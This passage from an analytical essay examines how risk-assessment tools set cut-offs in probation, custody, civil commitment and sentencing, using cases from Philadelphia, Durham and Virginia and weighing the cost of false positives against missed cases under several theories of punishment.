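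The department's leaders again started from a ratio of 10 to 1. The model built on it put far more people in the high-risk group than staff could supervise. After weeks of reviewing caseloads and staffing, leaders concluded that they could treat at most about 15 percent of cases as high risk. The researchers then rebuilt the model several times until the group was small enough.

Barnes and Hyatt give the final cost ratio as about 2.6, and the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013) reports that officials decided a miss was 2.6 times as costly as a false positive. This figure is the final model's 11,700 false positives divided by its 4,468 misses, so it too is an error ratio. Chouldechova's range of cost estimates, which included one from Philadelphia, also starts at 2.6.

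An error ratio like this depends heavily on the number of places. False positives minus misses always equals the number of people flagged minus the number who reoffend. The final model flagged 18,812 of 119,935 cases, and 11,580 cases led to a serious charge, so false positives had to outnumber misses by 7,232 whatever model the department used. A lottery for the same 18,812 places would have produced about 1.7 false positives per miss. A more accurate model would have produced more than 2.6, even with no change in how harmful anyone considered robbery. Assuming equal bell curves, the department's actual cut-off corresponds to a risk of about 18 percent, which implies a cost ratio of about 4.5.

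The limit on staff even affected what counted as a serious offence. If the department had followed people for five years instead of two, or added burglary and simple assault to the list, more than 15 percent of cases would have ended in a "serious" offence. Because the department flagged only 15 percent of cases, misses would then have outnumbered false positives. Officials would not accept that, so they kept the two-year period and the narrower list.

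When the number of places is fixed and everyone would benefit about equally from one, an agency can sensibly set the cut-off by capacity, filling places from the highest score down until they run out. But capacity doesn't show whether the last place is worth filling or whether the agency needs more staff. To judge that, officials have to set a second cut-off by weighing the harm of a false positive against the harm of a missed case, then compare the two cut-offs. If the second one flags fewer people than there are places, some places should stay empty, and if it flags more, officials have an argument for a bigger budget. In Philadelphia, the high-risk share rose from 12 percent in the first version to 14.9 percent in the third as the department grew more comfortable with larger high-risk caseloads, without any new evidence about the harm of either error.

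How well the tool chooses people for the available places is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The third version caught 61 percent of the cases that led to serious offending in the data used to build it, but only 35 percent when Barnes and Hyatt tested it on cases from 2001 that they had not used to build it. Flagging 15 percent of people at random would have caught about 15 percent. They suggest that the result fell because the two samples differed slightly. Another possible reason is that the 119,988 cases used to build the tool came from only 71,976 people. The forest estimates its accuracy by testing each tree on cases that the tree did not use, but some of those cases belonged to people whose other cases it did use, often with much the same history and the same later offence. That would make the 61 percent too high.

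The 2001 cases also show that some people counted as false positives did face a new serious charge, but later than predicted. Within eight years, 45 percent of the people flagged as high risk had faced such a charge, compared with 14 percent of those rated low risk.

### Cautious and dangerous errors in Durham

Durham Constabulary worked with researchers at the University of Cambridge on the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which was used to advise custody officers about people under arrest. According to the University of Cambridge, the tool was trained on 104,000 earlier custody cases, each followed up for two years, and the researchers installed it in mid-2016. It was a random forest, like the Philadelphia models, and it rated each suspect as low, medium or high risk.

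The developers call it a "cautious" error when the tool rates someone as riskier than he turns out to be, and a "dangerous" error when it rates someone as safer. They built the tool to make more cautious errors than dangerous ones. In *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, the campaign group Fair Trials counts this deliberate overestimation among the tool's serious flaws.

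Overestimating someone's risk may be the cautious choice when the result is an extra probation appointment. But ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* describes HART as a tool to help officers decide whether to keep a suspect in custody. Overestimating risk there could mean more time in a cell for someone whom no court has convicted. Durham could argue, as Philadelphia did, that missing a dangerous person does great harm, but it could not so easily argue that flagging someone does little harm.

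ITPro reported that in a 2013 trial, during which officers did not see the ratings, the tool's low-risk forecasts were right 98 percent of the time and its high-risk forecasts 88 percent. These percentages probably measure something easier than the share of forecasts that were correct, such as how often the tool avoided the worst mistakes. If 88 of every 100 high-risk ratings had been correct, the other 12 would have been cautious errors. The tool was built to make fewer dangerous errors than cautious ones, so it would have missed fewer than 12 truly high-risk suspects for every 88 it caught. That would mean it caught nearly nine in ten of them, and no recidivism tool in general use comes close to that.

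Officers kept the final decision, so their judgement was supposed to correct the tool's errors. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions* reports that a review found large differences between the officers' forecasts and the tool's. The force changed the model because of concerns that it could discriminate against people from poorer areas. Later research found HART only "marginally" better than officers at predicting reoffending, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*. An officer has no obvious reason to defer to a tool that is about as accurate as he is, and his overrides will remove some false positives and add some misses.

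Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because refreshing the model and meeting ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. Fair Trials counts more than 12,000 people assessed, though it dates the tool's use from 2016 to 2021. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, a paper on the lessons of HART, concludes that some decisions affect people's welfare so much that algorithms should not influence them.

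### What a second assessment can correct

The best argument for a low cut-off at the first stage is that a second assessment can clear people who were wrongly flagged but can't find those who were missed, because only flagged people are assessed again.

Among the same 1,000 people, of whom 200 will reoffend, the low cut-off sends 190 reoffenders and 653 others to a second assessment. Suppose that this assessment makes its errors independently of the score, and flags 70 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of others (invented figures, but a good instrument could achieve them). It would leave 133 reoffenders and 196 others flagged. If the agency used the middle cut-off first, the second assessment would receive 117 reoffenders and 240 others, and would leave 82 reoffenders and 72 others flagged. Starting with the low cut-off therefore catches 51 more reoffenders, but it requires 486 more assessments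 and still wrongly flags 124 more people.

The follow-up assessment also has to be independent of the score. An assessor who has seen a high score and trusts it may refer nearly everyone who was flagged, and then the screening cut-off decides the outcome.

### Virginia's statutory score

Virginia can hold a sex offender after his prison term ends if a court finds that he is a "sexually violent predator". The term means that he has a conviction for one of a list of offences and a mental abnormality or personality disorder that makes him likely to commit more sexual violence. This confinement, called civil commitment, lasts until a court considers the risk low enough.

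From 2006, the statute set the first cut-off. Prisons had to refer anyone who scored 5 or more on the Static-99, a points scale for sex offenders, or 4 or more if the victim was under 13. The statute later also allowed a similar score on a comparable instrument (Code of Virginia, 2015). People who scored below the cut-off went free at the end of their sentence.

The legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, reported in *Review of the Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators* (2012) that 743 of the 3,140 prisoners screened between 2006 and mid-2011, or 24 percent, reached the threshold. Courts found 40 percent of those referred to be sexually violent predators.

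The fixed score produced obvious errors that nobody could correct. One prisoner told a counsellor that he was still attracted to children and feared he could not control himself after release. He scored 3, so the state could not even examine him for commitment. Other prisoners scored high because of offences 30 years earlier, although illness had made them physically unable to offend again.

When Virginia changed its first-stage scale, the second stage did not keep the number of commitments steady. The scale used before 2006 flagged 5 to 7 percent of prisoners for further review, and the Static-99 flagged 22 to 26 percent. There were 38 commitments to the state's secure facility in the four years to 2006 and 228 in the next four. The legislature had also added offences to the list, but JLARC attributes most of the growth to the new scale and score. In 2009, 63 people entered the facility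 and only six left, through release or death. In 2011 the state was spending about $91,000 a year on each resident.

The scale's developers found that each score meant a lower risk than they had believed in 2006, and they issued new estimates and a revised version. After those updates, Virginia assessed at least 275 prisoners on the old version, and 224 of them would not have reached a comparable risk threshold on the new one. In full evaluations, psychologists and psychiatrists still found nearly half of the 224 to be predators. Courts had already committed 30 of them, and JLARC expected at least 25 more commitments.

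Evaluators may have noticed disorders that the scale does not measure. But individual evaluators found between 28 and 75 percent of prisoners to be predators, so a prisoner's chances may have depended partly on who examined him. JLARC recommended that the review committee not see the evaluator's finding, because it might sway the committee. It also recommended that the state order a second evaluation when the score, the evaluator and the committee disagreed.

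### Virginia after the score

The legislature removed the score from the law in 2018. The current statute, the Code of Virginia's *Civil Commitment of Sexually Violent Predators*, requires only an "evidence-based assessment protocol" approved by the heads of the prison and behavioural health departments. A psychiatrist or psychologist then examines each prisoner the protocol identifies. A committee makes a recommendation, the Attorney General decides whether to file a petition, and a court decides the case. Once the Attorney General files, the court must order the prisoner held until the case ends. A prisoner flagged at the first stage can therefore be held past his release date even if he wins.

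The current protocol combines the revised scale, the Static-99R, with factors that raise or lower a person's risk, according to the state's Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services (DBHDS). Before it had any results, DBHDS (2018) expected referrals to fall slightly and the number of people whom courts found to be predators to stay the same. The table compares five years under the old score (DBHDS, *Sexually Violent Predator Screening Protocol Report 2019*, 2019) with the four most recent years with no estimated figures (DBHDS, 2026).

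| Year of release | Screened | Referred | Found to be predators | Predators per 100 referred | Predators per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 2,498 | 528 (21%) | 261 | 49 | 104 |
| 2021–2024 | 1,772 | 146 (8%) | 100 | 68 | 56 |

Raising the cut-off on an unchanged score would normally increase the share of successful referrals. The higher share in DBHDS (2025) therefore does not show that the protocol identifies high-risk prisoners more accurately, although the report takes it as a sign of this. The protocol is certainly stricter, and it may also be a better screen.

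In DBHDS's *Sexually Violent Predator Screening Protocol Report 2020* (2020), the department attributes the fall in the number of people found to be predators to fewer eligible prisoners coming up for release. That explains only a small part of the fall, because the number screened each year dropped by 11 percent, from about 500 to 443, while the number found to be predators dropped by more than half. Courts now find 56 predators per 1,000 prisoners screened, down from 104.

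If the two groups of prisoners were alike, the new protocol refers only about half of the people whom courts would once have committed. The table counts court findings, not sexual offences, so it doesn't show whether the rest are missed cases. Some of the earlier findings rested on risk estimates that the scale's developers had already lowered. The department also notes that prisoners entering the system have longer sentences than before, so later groups may be older and less dangerous on release. The state could settle the question by counting new sexual offences among the people it screened but did not refer. The annual reports do not include this count.

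A similar two-stage design could sort calls to the police about domestic abuse, but the balance of harms is different. Flagging a call can bring protection to a victim, and a call dropped at the first stage may get no further attention. Ranking calls by criminal history, as the study of domestic abuse cases recommended, will tend to miss abusers with no police record. Lowering the cut-off helps only if it is low enough to include people with no record, and then the first stage no longer sorts the calls. The second stage is weak too, because the existing questionnaire adds little. Police forces in this position have good reason to avoid missed cases but no reliable way to correct the false positives that a low cut-off would bring.

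### What closer supervision does

Whether being flagged helps people, or at least does them no harm, depends on what happens next. In Philadelphia's special unit for people flagged by the murder forecast, officers had fewer than 20 cases each and could offer cognitive behavioural therapy and help with health, literacy and job skills. Berk and colleagues did not know whether any of this prevented murders, and they proposed a randomised trial to find out. They also reported that some people committed new crimes so soon after intake that the unit had no time to help them. The National Institute of Justice points out that the project behind the later tool did not study the effect of supervision either.

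Gill (2010), in *The Effects of Sanction Intensity on Criminal Conduct*, combined the available trials of intensive probation and found no evidence that people in these programmes did better than people under ordinary supervision. She suggests that programmes should focus more on managing behaviour and less on the number of meetings or the size of caseloads. She also reports a randomised trial in Philadelphia, where low-risk probationers who received less supervision than usual did not reoffend more than those who received the usual amount.

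Closer supervision can also harm the person supervised. An officer can report a probationer for breaking a rule, which is called a technical violation, even if the person has committed no new crime. Berk and colleagues mention that a violation as small as a missed appointment can lead to time in prison. Everyone the later Philadelphia tool rates as high risk comes under the same protocol, which sets how often they report, what rules they follow and how likely they are to be sanctioned for a breach.

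More appointments mean more chances to miss one. Suppose a probationer misses 2 percent of his appointments. If he reports monthly for two years, he has a 38 percent chance of missing at least one. If he reports weekly, the chance is 88 percent. He is equally reliable on either schedule, but his record looks worse when he reports weekly. Someone wrongly flagged as high risk can therefore end up in jail because of the extra supervision that the flag brought.

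Gill's findings also weaken the premise that a miss does great harm, because a miss does only as much harm as the flag would have prevented. If the Philadelphia unit prevented one in ten of the murders and attempted murders among the people flagged, it would have to take on about 160 people to prevent one such crime. That might well be worthwhile if the unit offered therapy and job training, which could also help the other 159, but it would be harder to defend if the unit offered only more frequent reporting.

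The evidence is better for using low scores to decide whom to supervise less. Gill found that the department's model was good at identifying people unlikely to commit serious offences. Some of the people it rates as low risk will still offend, but judging by the trial, they would have offended about as often under ordinary supervision. A department can therefore accept these misses more easily than misses in a murder forecast, and its officers can spend the time saved on people who might benefit from it.

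## Sentencing: predictions that add punishment and predictions that spare it

When a judge treats a high score as a reason for prison or a longer term, the person flagged loses months or years of liberty. If that person would not have reoffended, the extra time prevents no crime and cannot be given back. Virginia's screening of sex offenders at least sent flagged prisoners on to a psychologist, a committee and a court. A sentenced defendant may appeal, but the appeal court cannot test the prediction, because a defendant in prison has no chance to show that they would not have reoffended if free.

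*Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) also notes that a released person who commits a serious crime is a visible mistake, whereas someone who serves an unnecessary sentence cannot easily show that he would have stayed out of trouble. Officials therefore hear mostly about the first kind of error. Judges in Virginia told Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for the judge than locking up someone who would not have. Requiring few false positives in sentencing works against this incentive to lock people up.

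A court that followed the rule literally would flag few people, if any, as high risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, a court that considers the two errors equally bad would flag only 23, and one that considers a false positive 10 times worse would flag nobody. Whether courts should follow the rule this strictly depends on the purpose of punishment.

### What four theories of punishment allow

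Andrew von Hirsch, whose *Doing Justice* (1976) helped turn American sentencing away from prediction, gives the strictest answer. In his view punishment expresses blame, so its severity should depend on the seriousness of what a person has done. This theory is known as just deserts. The legal scholar Richard Frase, whom Garrett and Monahan (2019) quote in *Assessing Risk*, sums it up by saying that offenders should be punished "because they deserve it", in proportion to their blameworthiness. A prediction concerns something the person has not done, so on this view a longer term for a future offence is undeserved even if the forecast is certain to come true.

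Von Hirsch's theory rules out using any cut-off to add punishment and nearly rules out using one to spare people. If two thieves committed the same theft and only the low-risk one gets probation, the other goes to prison because of his forecast. Von Hirsch would let risk affect the choice between penalties of about equal severity, such as two kinds of community sentence, but not between probation and prison.

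Norval Morris proposed a compromise he called limiting retributivism. As Garrett and Monahan describe it, what an offender deserves sets an upper limit on punishment, and within the range of "not undeserved" sentences a judge may consider other purposes, including the risk of reoffending. If a burglary deserves at most four years and two would be enough for a low-risk burglar, a high score can add at most two years. This limits the harm of each false positive but doesn't reduce the number of false positives.

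Morris also argued, with Marc Miller in 1985, that the state should treat a person as dangerous only if their risk is substantially higher than that of others with a similar record and offence. This test sets no minimum probability. If serious violence is rare, someone with a 6 percent risk might pass because similar offenders have a 3 percent risk. Of every 100 people with a 6 percent risk, 94 would serve extra time for an offence they were not going to commit.

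A British working party chaired by the sociologist Jean Floud took a third view in *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), known as the Floud report. The report treated the unavoidable risk of error as something to be distributed justly. If the state releases a dangerous offender, his potential victims bear the risk, and if it detains him, he bears the risk of being detained needlessly. In the report's view, ordinary citizens are entitled to a presumption that they are harmless, but a person who has already done or attempted grave harm forfeits it, and the state may then shift some of the risk onto him.

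That argument justifies longer protective sentences only for a small group, however high other people's scores are. Within the group, the Floud report proposed asking whether the offender was more likely to do grave harm again than other grave offenders of similar age and circumstances. This is another comparative test, and it sets no limit on false positives.

Cost-benefit sentencing has no such condition. Judge Michael Marcus criticised the drafts of the revised Model Penal Code for putting desert first. Marcus (2007) thought it would be more reasonable in most cases to "make our best evidence-based efforts at crime reduction" and assume that the other purposes of sentencing would not suffer. Judge Michael Wolff, describing Missouri's reforms, similarly wanted states to aim at reducing recidivism, with probation officers estimating each offender's risk and identifying the treatment most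 likely to lower it.

Neither judge proposed a formula, but the natural one is the H/(eD) rule, under which a court imprisons someone when their risk of offending exceeds the harm of prison divided by the harm it is expected to prevent. The cut-off might be 2 percent for murder and above 100 percent for shoplifting, so a court would never imprison someone to prevent shoplifting. Cost-benefit sentencing is therefore the only one of the four positions that yields a number. It also requires the most evidence, because a court needs to know how much crime a prison term prevents as well as how likely the person is to offend.

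American law is closer to Morris's view. According to the legal scholar Christopher Lewis, supporters of risk-based sentencing rely on limiting retributivism, which the Model Penal Code also adopts. Courts have not required predictions of future crime to be very accurate. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the US Supreme Court upheld death sentences that depend on a finding of future dangerousness, reasoning that "any sentencing authority must predict a convicted person's probable future conduct". In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), it allowed psychiatrists to testify about future violence at capital sentencing hearings, although the American Psychiatric Association had told it that two out of three such predictions were wrong.

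### When a "positive" means low risk

A score can also lead to a lighter sentence. *Risk Assessment*, an early brief on Virginia's tool, describes the tool as a way to identify people whom the sentencing guidelines would send to prison or jail but who have the lowest probability of a new felony conviction. The state then recommends them for diversion, a lesser sanction such as probation.

In a diversion tool, the "positive" result is low risk, so the names of the two errors are reversed. A false positive is someone who gets probation and reoffends, and a false negative is someone who goes to prison but would not have reoffended. A court that kept false positives low in such a tool would therefore be protecting the public rather than the defendant.

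The table uses neither word. It covers 1,000 people who would all go to prison under the guidelines, 200 of whom would reoffend, and uses the same score (AUC 0.70) and the same three cut-offs as before. People who score below the cut-off are diverted, and those above it go to prison.

| Cut-off | People diverted | Of these, people who reoffend | People sent to prison | Of these, people who would not reoffend |
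|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 157 | 10 | 843 | 653 |
| Middle | 643 | 83 | 357 | 240 |
| High | 923 | 163 | 77 | 40 |

A court that wanted to send few harmless people to prison would use the high cut-off and divert 923 of the 1,000. Diversion programmes instead pick out a small group with very low risk and leave everyone else's sentence unchanged, so they operate near the low cut-off, where a screening programme should be under the rule.

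Whether that is a mistake depends on what would have happened without the score. If all 1,000 people were going to prison, the low cut-off spares 147 harmless people and leaves the other 653 no worse off. If all 1,000 would have received probation and a high score adds prison, the same cut-off imprisons 653 harmless people who would have been free. The false positive rate is 82 percent in both cases, so an error rate alone does not show whether a sentencing tool is lenient or harsh.

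This defence of a strict diversion test assumes that judges sentence people above the cut-off as they would have without the test. But a judge who learns that a defendant did not qualify as low risk may read the result as a warning and give him a longer sentence.

### Why the Model Penal Code trusts low scores more

The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, approved a new version of the Model Penal Code's sentencing provisions in 2017. States are free to adopt or ignore them. The section on risk, numbered 6B.09 in the drafts, is now section 9.08, "Evidence-Based Sentencing; Offender Treatment Needs and Risk of Reoffending".

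The Code's central passage, which Garrett and Monahan quote, requires sentencing commissions to develop instruments that identify offenders who present "an unusually low risk to public safety". Where accurate identification is "reasonably feasible", the judge may give such an offender a community sanction instead of prison, or a shorter term than the statute or guidelines indicate. Reitz and Klingele, who drafted the Code as its reporters, write in *Workable Limits on Mass Punishment* (2019) that the judge may do so even when the offence carries a mandatory minimum sentence.

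Using risk to justify prison is much harder under the Code. Reitz and Klingele list several limits:

- The sentence must stay within what the offence deserves, and appeal courts are meant to enforce this without deferring to the legislature.
- Only "dangerous" reoffending counts, so a judge may not lock up a minor offender for being a persistent one.
- It must be "reasonable to believe" that the defendant is dangerous and that confinement is necessary to prevent serious reoffending.

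They think most American sentencing today would fail the last test. The Code leaves it to the courts to define "dangerous" and to turn "reasonable to believe" into a probability. If judges read "reasonable to believe" as "more likely than not", the cut-off would be 50 percent, and with current tools almost nobody would reach it for serious violence.

Reitz and Klingele justify the difference partly by statistics. Far more people will never commit another serious crime than will, so people who are truly low risk offer "a bigger target to shoot at". The next table shows a test of this claim with the same score. The high-risk label applies to people above the high cut-off, who include 18 percent of reoffenders and 5 percent of non-reoffenders. The low-risk label applies to people below the low cut-off, who include 18 percent of non-reoffenders and 5 percent of reoffenders.

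| Share of the group who reoffend | High-risk labels that are correct | Low-risk labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 99% |
| 20% | 48% | 94% |
| 50% | 79% | 79% |
| 59% | 84% | 72% |

The score is equally informative at both ends, since each label is about 3.7 times as likely to go to people it describes correctly as to people it doesn't. Low-risk labels are correct more often than high-risk labels only where reoffending is uncommon. Among the American prisoners released in 1994, the base rate for rearrest of any kind was 59 percent, so the high-risk label is correct more often. Reitz and Klingele are right about serious crime, which is what they have in mind, but their argument does not apply to tools that count every arrest.

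When reoffending is rare, a high share of correct low-risk labels can make a tool look better than it is, as can high overall accuracy. The fair measure of a diversion tool is how much less often the people it selects reoffend than the whole group does. In the 20 percent row, they reoffend about a third as often, which is a real gain.

Studies of actual tools also show that low-risk labels are right more often than high-risk ones. The meta-analysis of 68 studies by Fazel and colleagues (2012), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for its AUCs, also reported how often the labels were right. For tools that predict violence, a median of 41 percent of the people rated moderate or high risk went on to commit a violent offence, and 91 percent of those rated low risk did not. The researchers concluded that the tools could screen out low-risk people but should not by themselves decide detention, sentencing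 or release. Their 2022 review of tools used at sentencing found AUCs in much the same range, which gives no sign that high-risk labels have become more accurate since.

The case for treating low-risk and high-risk labels differently rests partly on accuracy and partly on the harm that errors cause. A person wrongly labelled high-risk loses years of freedom, while wrongly labelling someone low-risk exposes the public to a risk that every community sentence carries. The argument from harm does not depend on the base rate, so someone who rejects the statistical argument can still accept it.

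The Code also moves decisions about risk from parole boards to courtrooms. Reitz and Klingele point out that a prisoner before a parole board has no right to a lawyer and cannot see the scoring sheet, so an error in his recorded criminal history may go unnoticed. At sentencing he has a right to appeal and a lawyer who can question the score and the instrument. McGarraugh (2013), in *Up or Out*, defended this part of an earlier draft but wanted the statute to define "sufficiently reliable", the undefined standard that instruments had to meet before being admitted into sentencing guidelines. Garrett and Monahan quote the final wording, "reasonably feasible", which is no more exact.

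Slobogin (2024) thinks it is a mistake to rely on sentencing judges. In most states, prosecutors largely fix the sentence range through the charges they choose, so even a low-risk offender often gets a long term. He wants states to change these fixed sentences so that release can depend on risk. Reitz and Klingele reply, in effect, that parole boards had this power and became more severe with it. One Pennsylvania judge told them he had imposed a term of 5 to 10 years expecting the defendant to serve five, but five years later the board was holding such prisoners for much longer. Slobogin's proposal depends on boards releasing people with low scores, and the history that Reitz and Klingele describe gives little reason to expect this without a binding rule.

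### Virginia's cut-off for diversion

Virginia has the longest experience of using risk scores to divert offenders from prison. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened prison terms for violent crime. To make room in the prisons, the legislature asked its new sentencing commission to find the 25 percent of prison-bound drug and property offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could give them other sanctions. The commission built a tool by 1996, tried it in pilot courts from 1997 and extended it across the state in July 2002. Garrett and Monahan note that the state publishes its instrument, while the makers of COMPAS do not publish theirs.

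The tool is a worksheet that adds up points. The items for larceny are now age, sex, earlier adult felony convictions, earlier adult imprisonment, and whether the person was on probation or under similar restrictions at the time. The guidelines recommend an alternative sanction for people who score below a cut-off and keep the ordinary recommendation for those above it.

The commission set the cut-off at 35 points, the score that would divert 25 percent of people if every judge followed the recommendation. It did not derive the cut-off from the costs of the two errors. According to *Sentencing by the Numbers*, a press article on the tool, 12 percent of felons at or below 35 points committed new crimes, compared with more than 38 percent of those above. The state later raised the cut-off to 38 points after calculating that recidivism would rise only slightly.

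These figures give a rough operating point if 250 of every 1,000 prison-bound people score low enough for diversion. About 30 of those 250 will be reconvicted, as will about 285 of the other 750. The tool therefore leaves 90 percent of the future reoffenders facing prison, together with 68 percent of the people who would not have been reconvicted. A false positive rate of 68 percent would be indefensible in a tool that added punishment, but this tool reduces the rate from 100 percent, since everyone in the group was already bound for prison.

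If we assume bell curves of equal width, a person at the cut-off had a risk of about 18 percent. The state therefore treated one wrongly diverted reoffender as about 4.6 times as bad as one unnecessary prison term. Philadelphia's probation cut-off implied almost the same ratio, although a false positive there led to closer supervision, not prison. McGarraugh describes Virginia's policy as diverting people with less than a 12 percent chance of reconviction, which would imply a ratio of about 7. But 12 percent looks more like the average risk of everyone below the cut-off, and people just below it had a higher risk.

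The commission's first director, Richard Kern, tested the model on prisoners released five years earlier and found that in three out of four cases it correctly predicted who would be reconvicted. Three out of four is probably the AUC, which is about 0.73 by the figures above. It cannot be the share of correct classifications at the 25 percent cut-off, which by the same figures is only about half.

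Between 2010 and 2012 the commission restudied the tool and replaced it with two, one for drug offences and one for property offences (larceny and fraud), because separate tools predicted better. Within three years of release, 12 percent of low-risk drug offenders had a new felony conviction, compared with 19 percent of low-risk property offenders. Among those rated higher risk, the figures were 44 percent for drug offenders and 38 percent for property offenders.

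### Judges and the recommendation

The score only produces a recommendation, and judges often reject it. Garrett and Monahan studied 7,416 people with a completed worksheet in fiscal year 2016. The tool rated 46 percent of them low risk, more than the 25 percent in the original plan, but only 42 percent of that group received an alternative sentence. Judges also gave alternative sentences to 941 people rated higher risk, so about 40 percent of all alternative sentences went to people the tool had not recommended for one.

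The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* shows the tool still in use, on a smaller group:

| | Fiscal year 2016 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 7,416 | 4,225 |
| Recommended for an alternative | 46% | 49% |
| Given an alternative when recommended | 42% | 49% |
| Diverted on a recommendation, as a share of all assessed | 19% | 24% |

The last figure is almost exactly the 25 percent that the legislature asked for in 1994. Virginia reached it because it recommended twice as many people for alternatives as planned and judges turned down half of them. This is a poor substitute for setting the cut-off at 25 percent, because judges disagree about which recommendations to accept. In 2016 one judge gave alternatives to 7 percent of low-risk defendants and another gave them to 85 percent.

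In about a third of the diverted cases in 2025, the judge's alternative to prison was a term of less than 12 months in a local jail. The tool excludes anyone with a current or earlier violent felony conviction, anyone who distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, and anyone facing a mandatory minimum. The Model Penal Code would let judges spare people in that last group.

Some of the variation comes from differences in local treatment resources. In the survey by Garrett and Monahan, 70 percent of the judges who replied called these resources less than adequate. The likelihood of a sentence without jail rose from 44 percent in the places with the fewest treatment resources to 71 percent in those with the most. This is a correlation, and richer areas may differ in other ways, but it agrees with what the judges said. Other judges distrusted the tool. One said he paid little attention to the worksheets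 and likened using them to going to psychics.

### What the tool changed

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation itself affects sentences by comparing defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off can be attributed to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The choice of judge seems to affect sentences much more than the score does.

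The researchers next compared defendants who were eligible for the tool with those who were not, before and after the state adopted it. Overall, the tool changed neither the likelihood of incarceration nor the length of sentences for nonviolent offenders, but judges gave less time to people with low scores and more to people with high ones. A tool meant only to spare people therefore also added punishment, and the defence of strict diversion tests depends on this not happening. Because the cut-off is so low on the risk scale, most people above it were not going to be reconvicted.

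Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced reoffending. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

Age explains part of this. Youth raises a risk score, but judges traditionally treat it as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. Monahan and Skeem (2016), in *Risk Assessment in Criminal Sentencing*, call confusing risk with blame one of the main problems of using scores in court. After Virginia adopted the tool, young defendants' likelihood of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences grew by 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent.

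Critics of judges often count such leniency as a prediction error, but Stevenson and Doleac think it is more often a deliberate choice. If they are right, earlier studies overestimated what scores could add. A follower of von Hirsch would say that the judges were right to overrule the tool, while a follower of Marcus would say that they let preventable crimes happen, and the data cannot settle that disagreement.

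Another common argument for diversion is that prison makes low-risk people more likely to reoffend. McGarraugh relies on it when she suggests that diversion may reduce crime, and so does Slobogin. Stevenson and Doleac used the jump at the cut-off to study people near it and found the opposite. Incarceration reduced their recidivism on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. Some of that effect must come simply from being locked up. Even so, Virginia's diversions probably caused some additional crime, so the case for them has to rest on liberty and savings. The state reported that diverting 555 people between 1997 and 1999 saved more than $8.5 million.

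Stevenson and Doleac also built their own model and found that even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. That figure makes the predictions look less useful than they are. Both the official score and their own still separated many defendants by risk. *Decision Points Risk Assessment Implementation* (2014), a paper for Maryland's sentencing commission, argues that when a tool supports a yes-or-no choice about confinement, the numbers of false positives and false negatives matter more than the variance explained.

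They found no change in racial disparities across the state. In the courts that relied on the tool most, sentences rose for Black defendants relative to white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with the same score. Because judges may ignore the recommendation, using the tool can produce a disparity that the score alone would not.

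### Virginia's cut-offs for longer sentences

Virginia also uses a score to add punishment. Since July 2001, its guidelines for sex offenders have included a tool that estimates the risk of rearrest for a new sex offence or another crime against a person. Anyone who scores 28 or more gets a recommendation of prison, and the top of the recommended range goes up:

| Score | Increase in the top of the range | If the ordinary top is 5 years |
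|---|---|---|
| 28 to 33 | 50% | 7.5 years |
| 34 to 43 | 100% | 10 years |
| 44 or more | 300% | 20 years |

The bottom and the midpoint of the range stay the same, so a judge can ignore the increase and still follow the guidelines. Under Morris's theory, the increase is acceptable only if the offence could deserve the longest sentence it allows. It is hard to see how the same offence can deserve at most five years when one person commits it and 20 when another does. A defender of the increase would have to argue that the ordinary range is deliberately narrower than the range of deserved sentences, and that the score merely lets judges use the rest of that range.

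Early on, scoring just above one of the tool's cut-offs rather than just below it made defendants 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated and their sentences 34 percent longer. Yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after the state adopted the tool, because judges became more lenient toward people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protects a judge from blame if the person reoffends. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes while on furlough were used in attack advertisements in the 1988 presidential election.

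Judges now seldom use the extra years. In fiscal year 2025, 133 people sentenced under the sexual assault and rape guidelines scored 28 or more, and by the commission's figures only eight of them received a sentence in the extended part of the range. None of those eight had been sentenced for rape. The results of both Virginia tools have been the opposite of what their designers intended. The tool meant to spare people moved prison time onto those with higher scores, and sentences became shorter overall after the state adopted the one meant to add punishment.

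### Pennsylvania's bands and the federal cut points

Pennsylvania's legislature told its sentencing commission in 2010 to develop a risk instrument, and after years of public opposition a version took effect in July 2020. It labels people higher or lower risk if their scores are about one standard deviation or more above or below the average for comparable offenders, and typical otherwise. A higher or lower risk label is a recommendation that the judge obtain more information, such as a fuller report on the defendant, before deciding the sentence, so the commission had in effect moved the score from sentencing to screening.

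One drawback of a band based on the average is that it selects about a sixth of people at each end, whatever their actual risk. The table shows what "one standard deviation above the average" means for a score with an AUC of 0.70 in three groups.

| Share of the group who reoffend | Risk at the upper boundary | Implied cost of a miss, compared with a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 11.5 times as bad |
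| 20% | 31% | 2.2 times as bad |
| 50% | 69% | less than half as bad |

The same rule is harsh on a low-risk group and lenient on a high-risk one. The harm is limited because the label only prompts a closer look, provided that judges don't read "higher risk" as a finding that the person is dangerous. The comparative tests of Morris and the Floud report have the same weakness, but prison time depends on their results.

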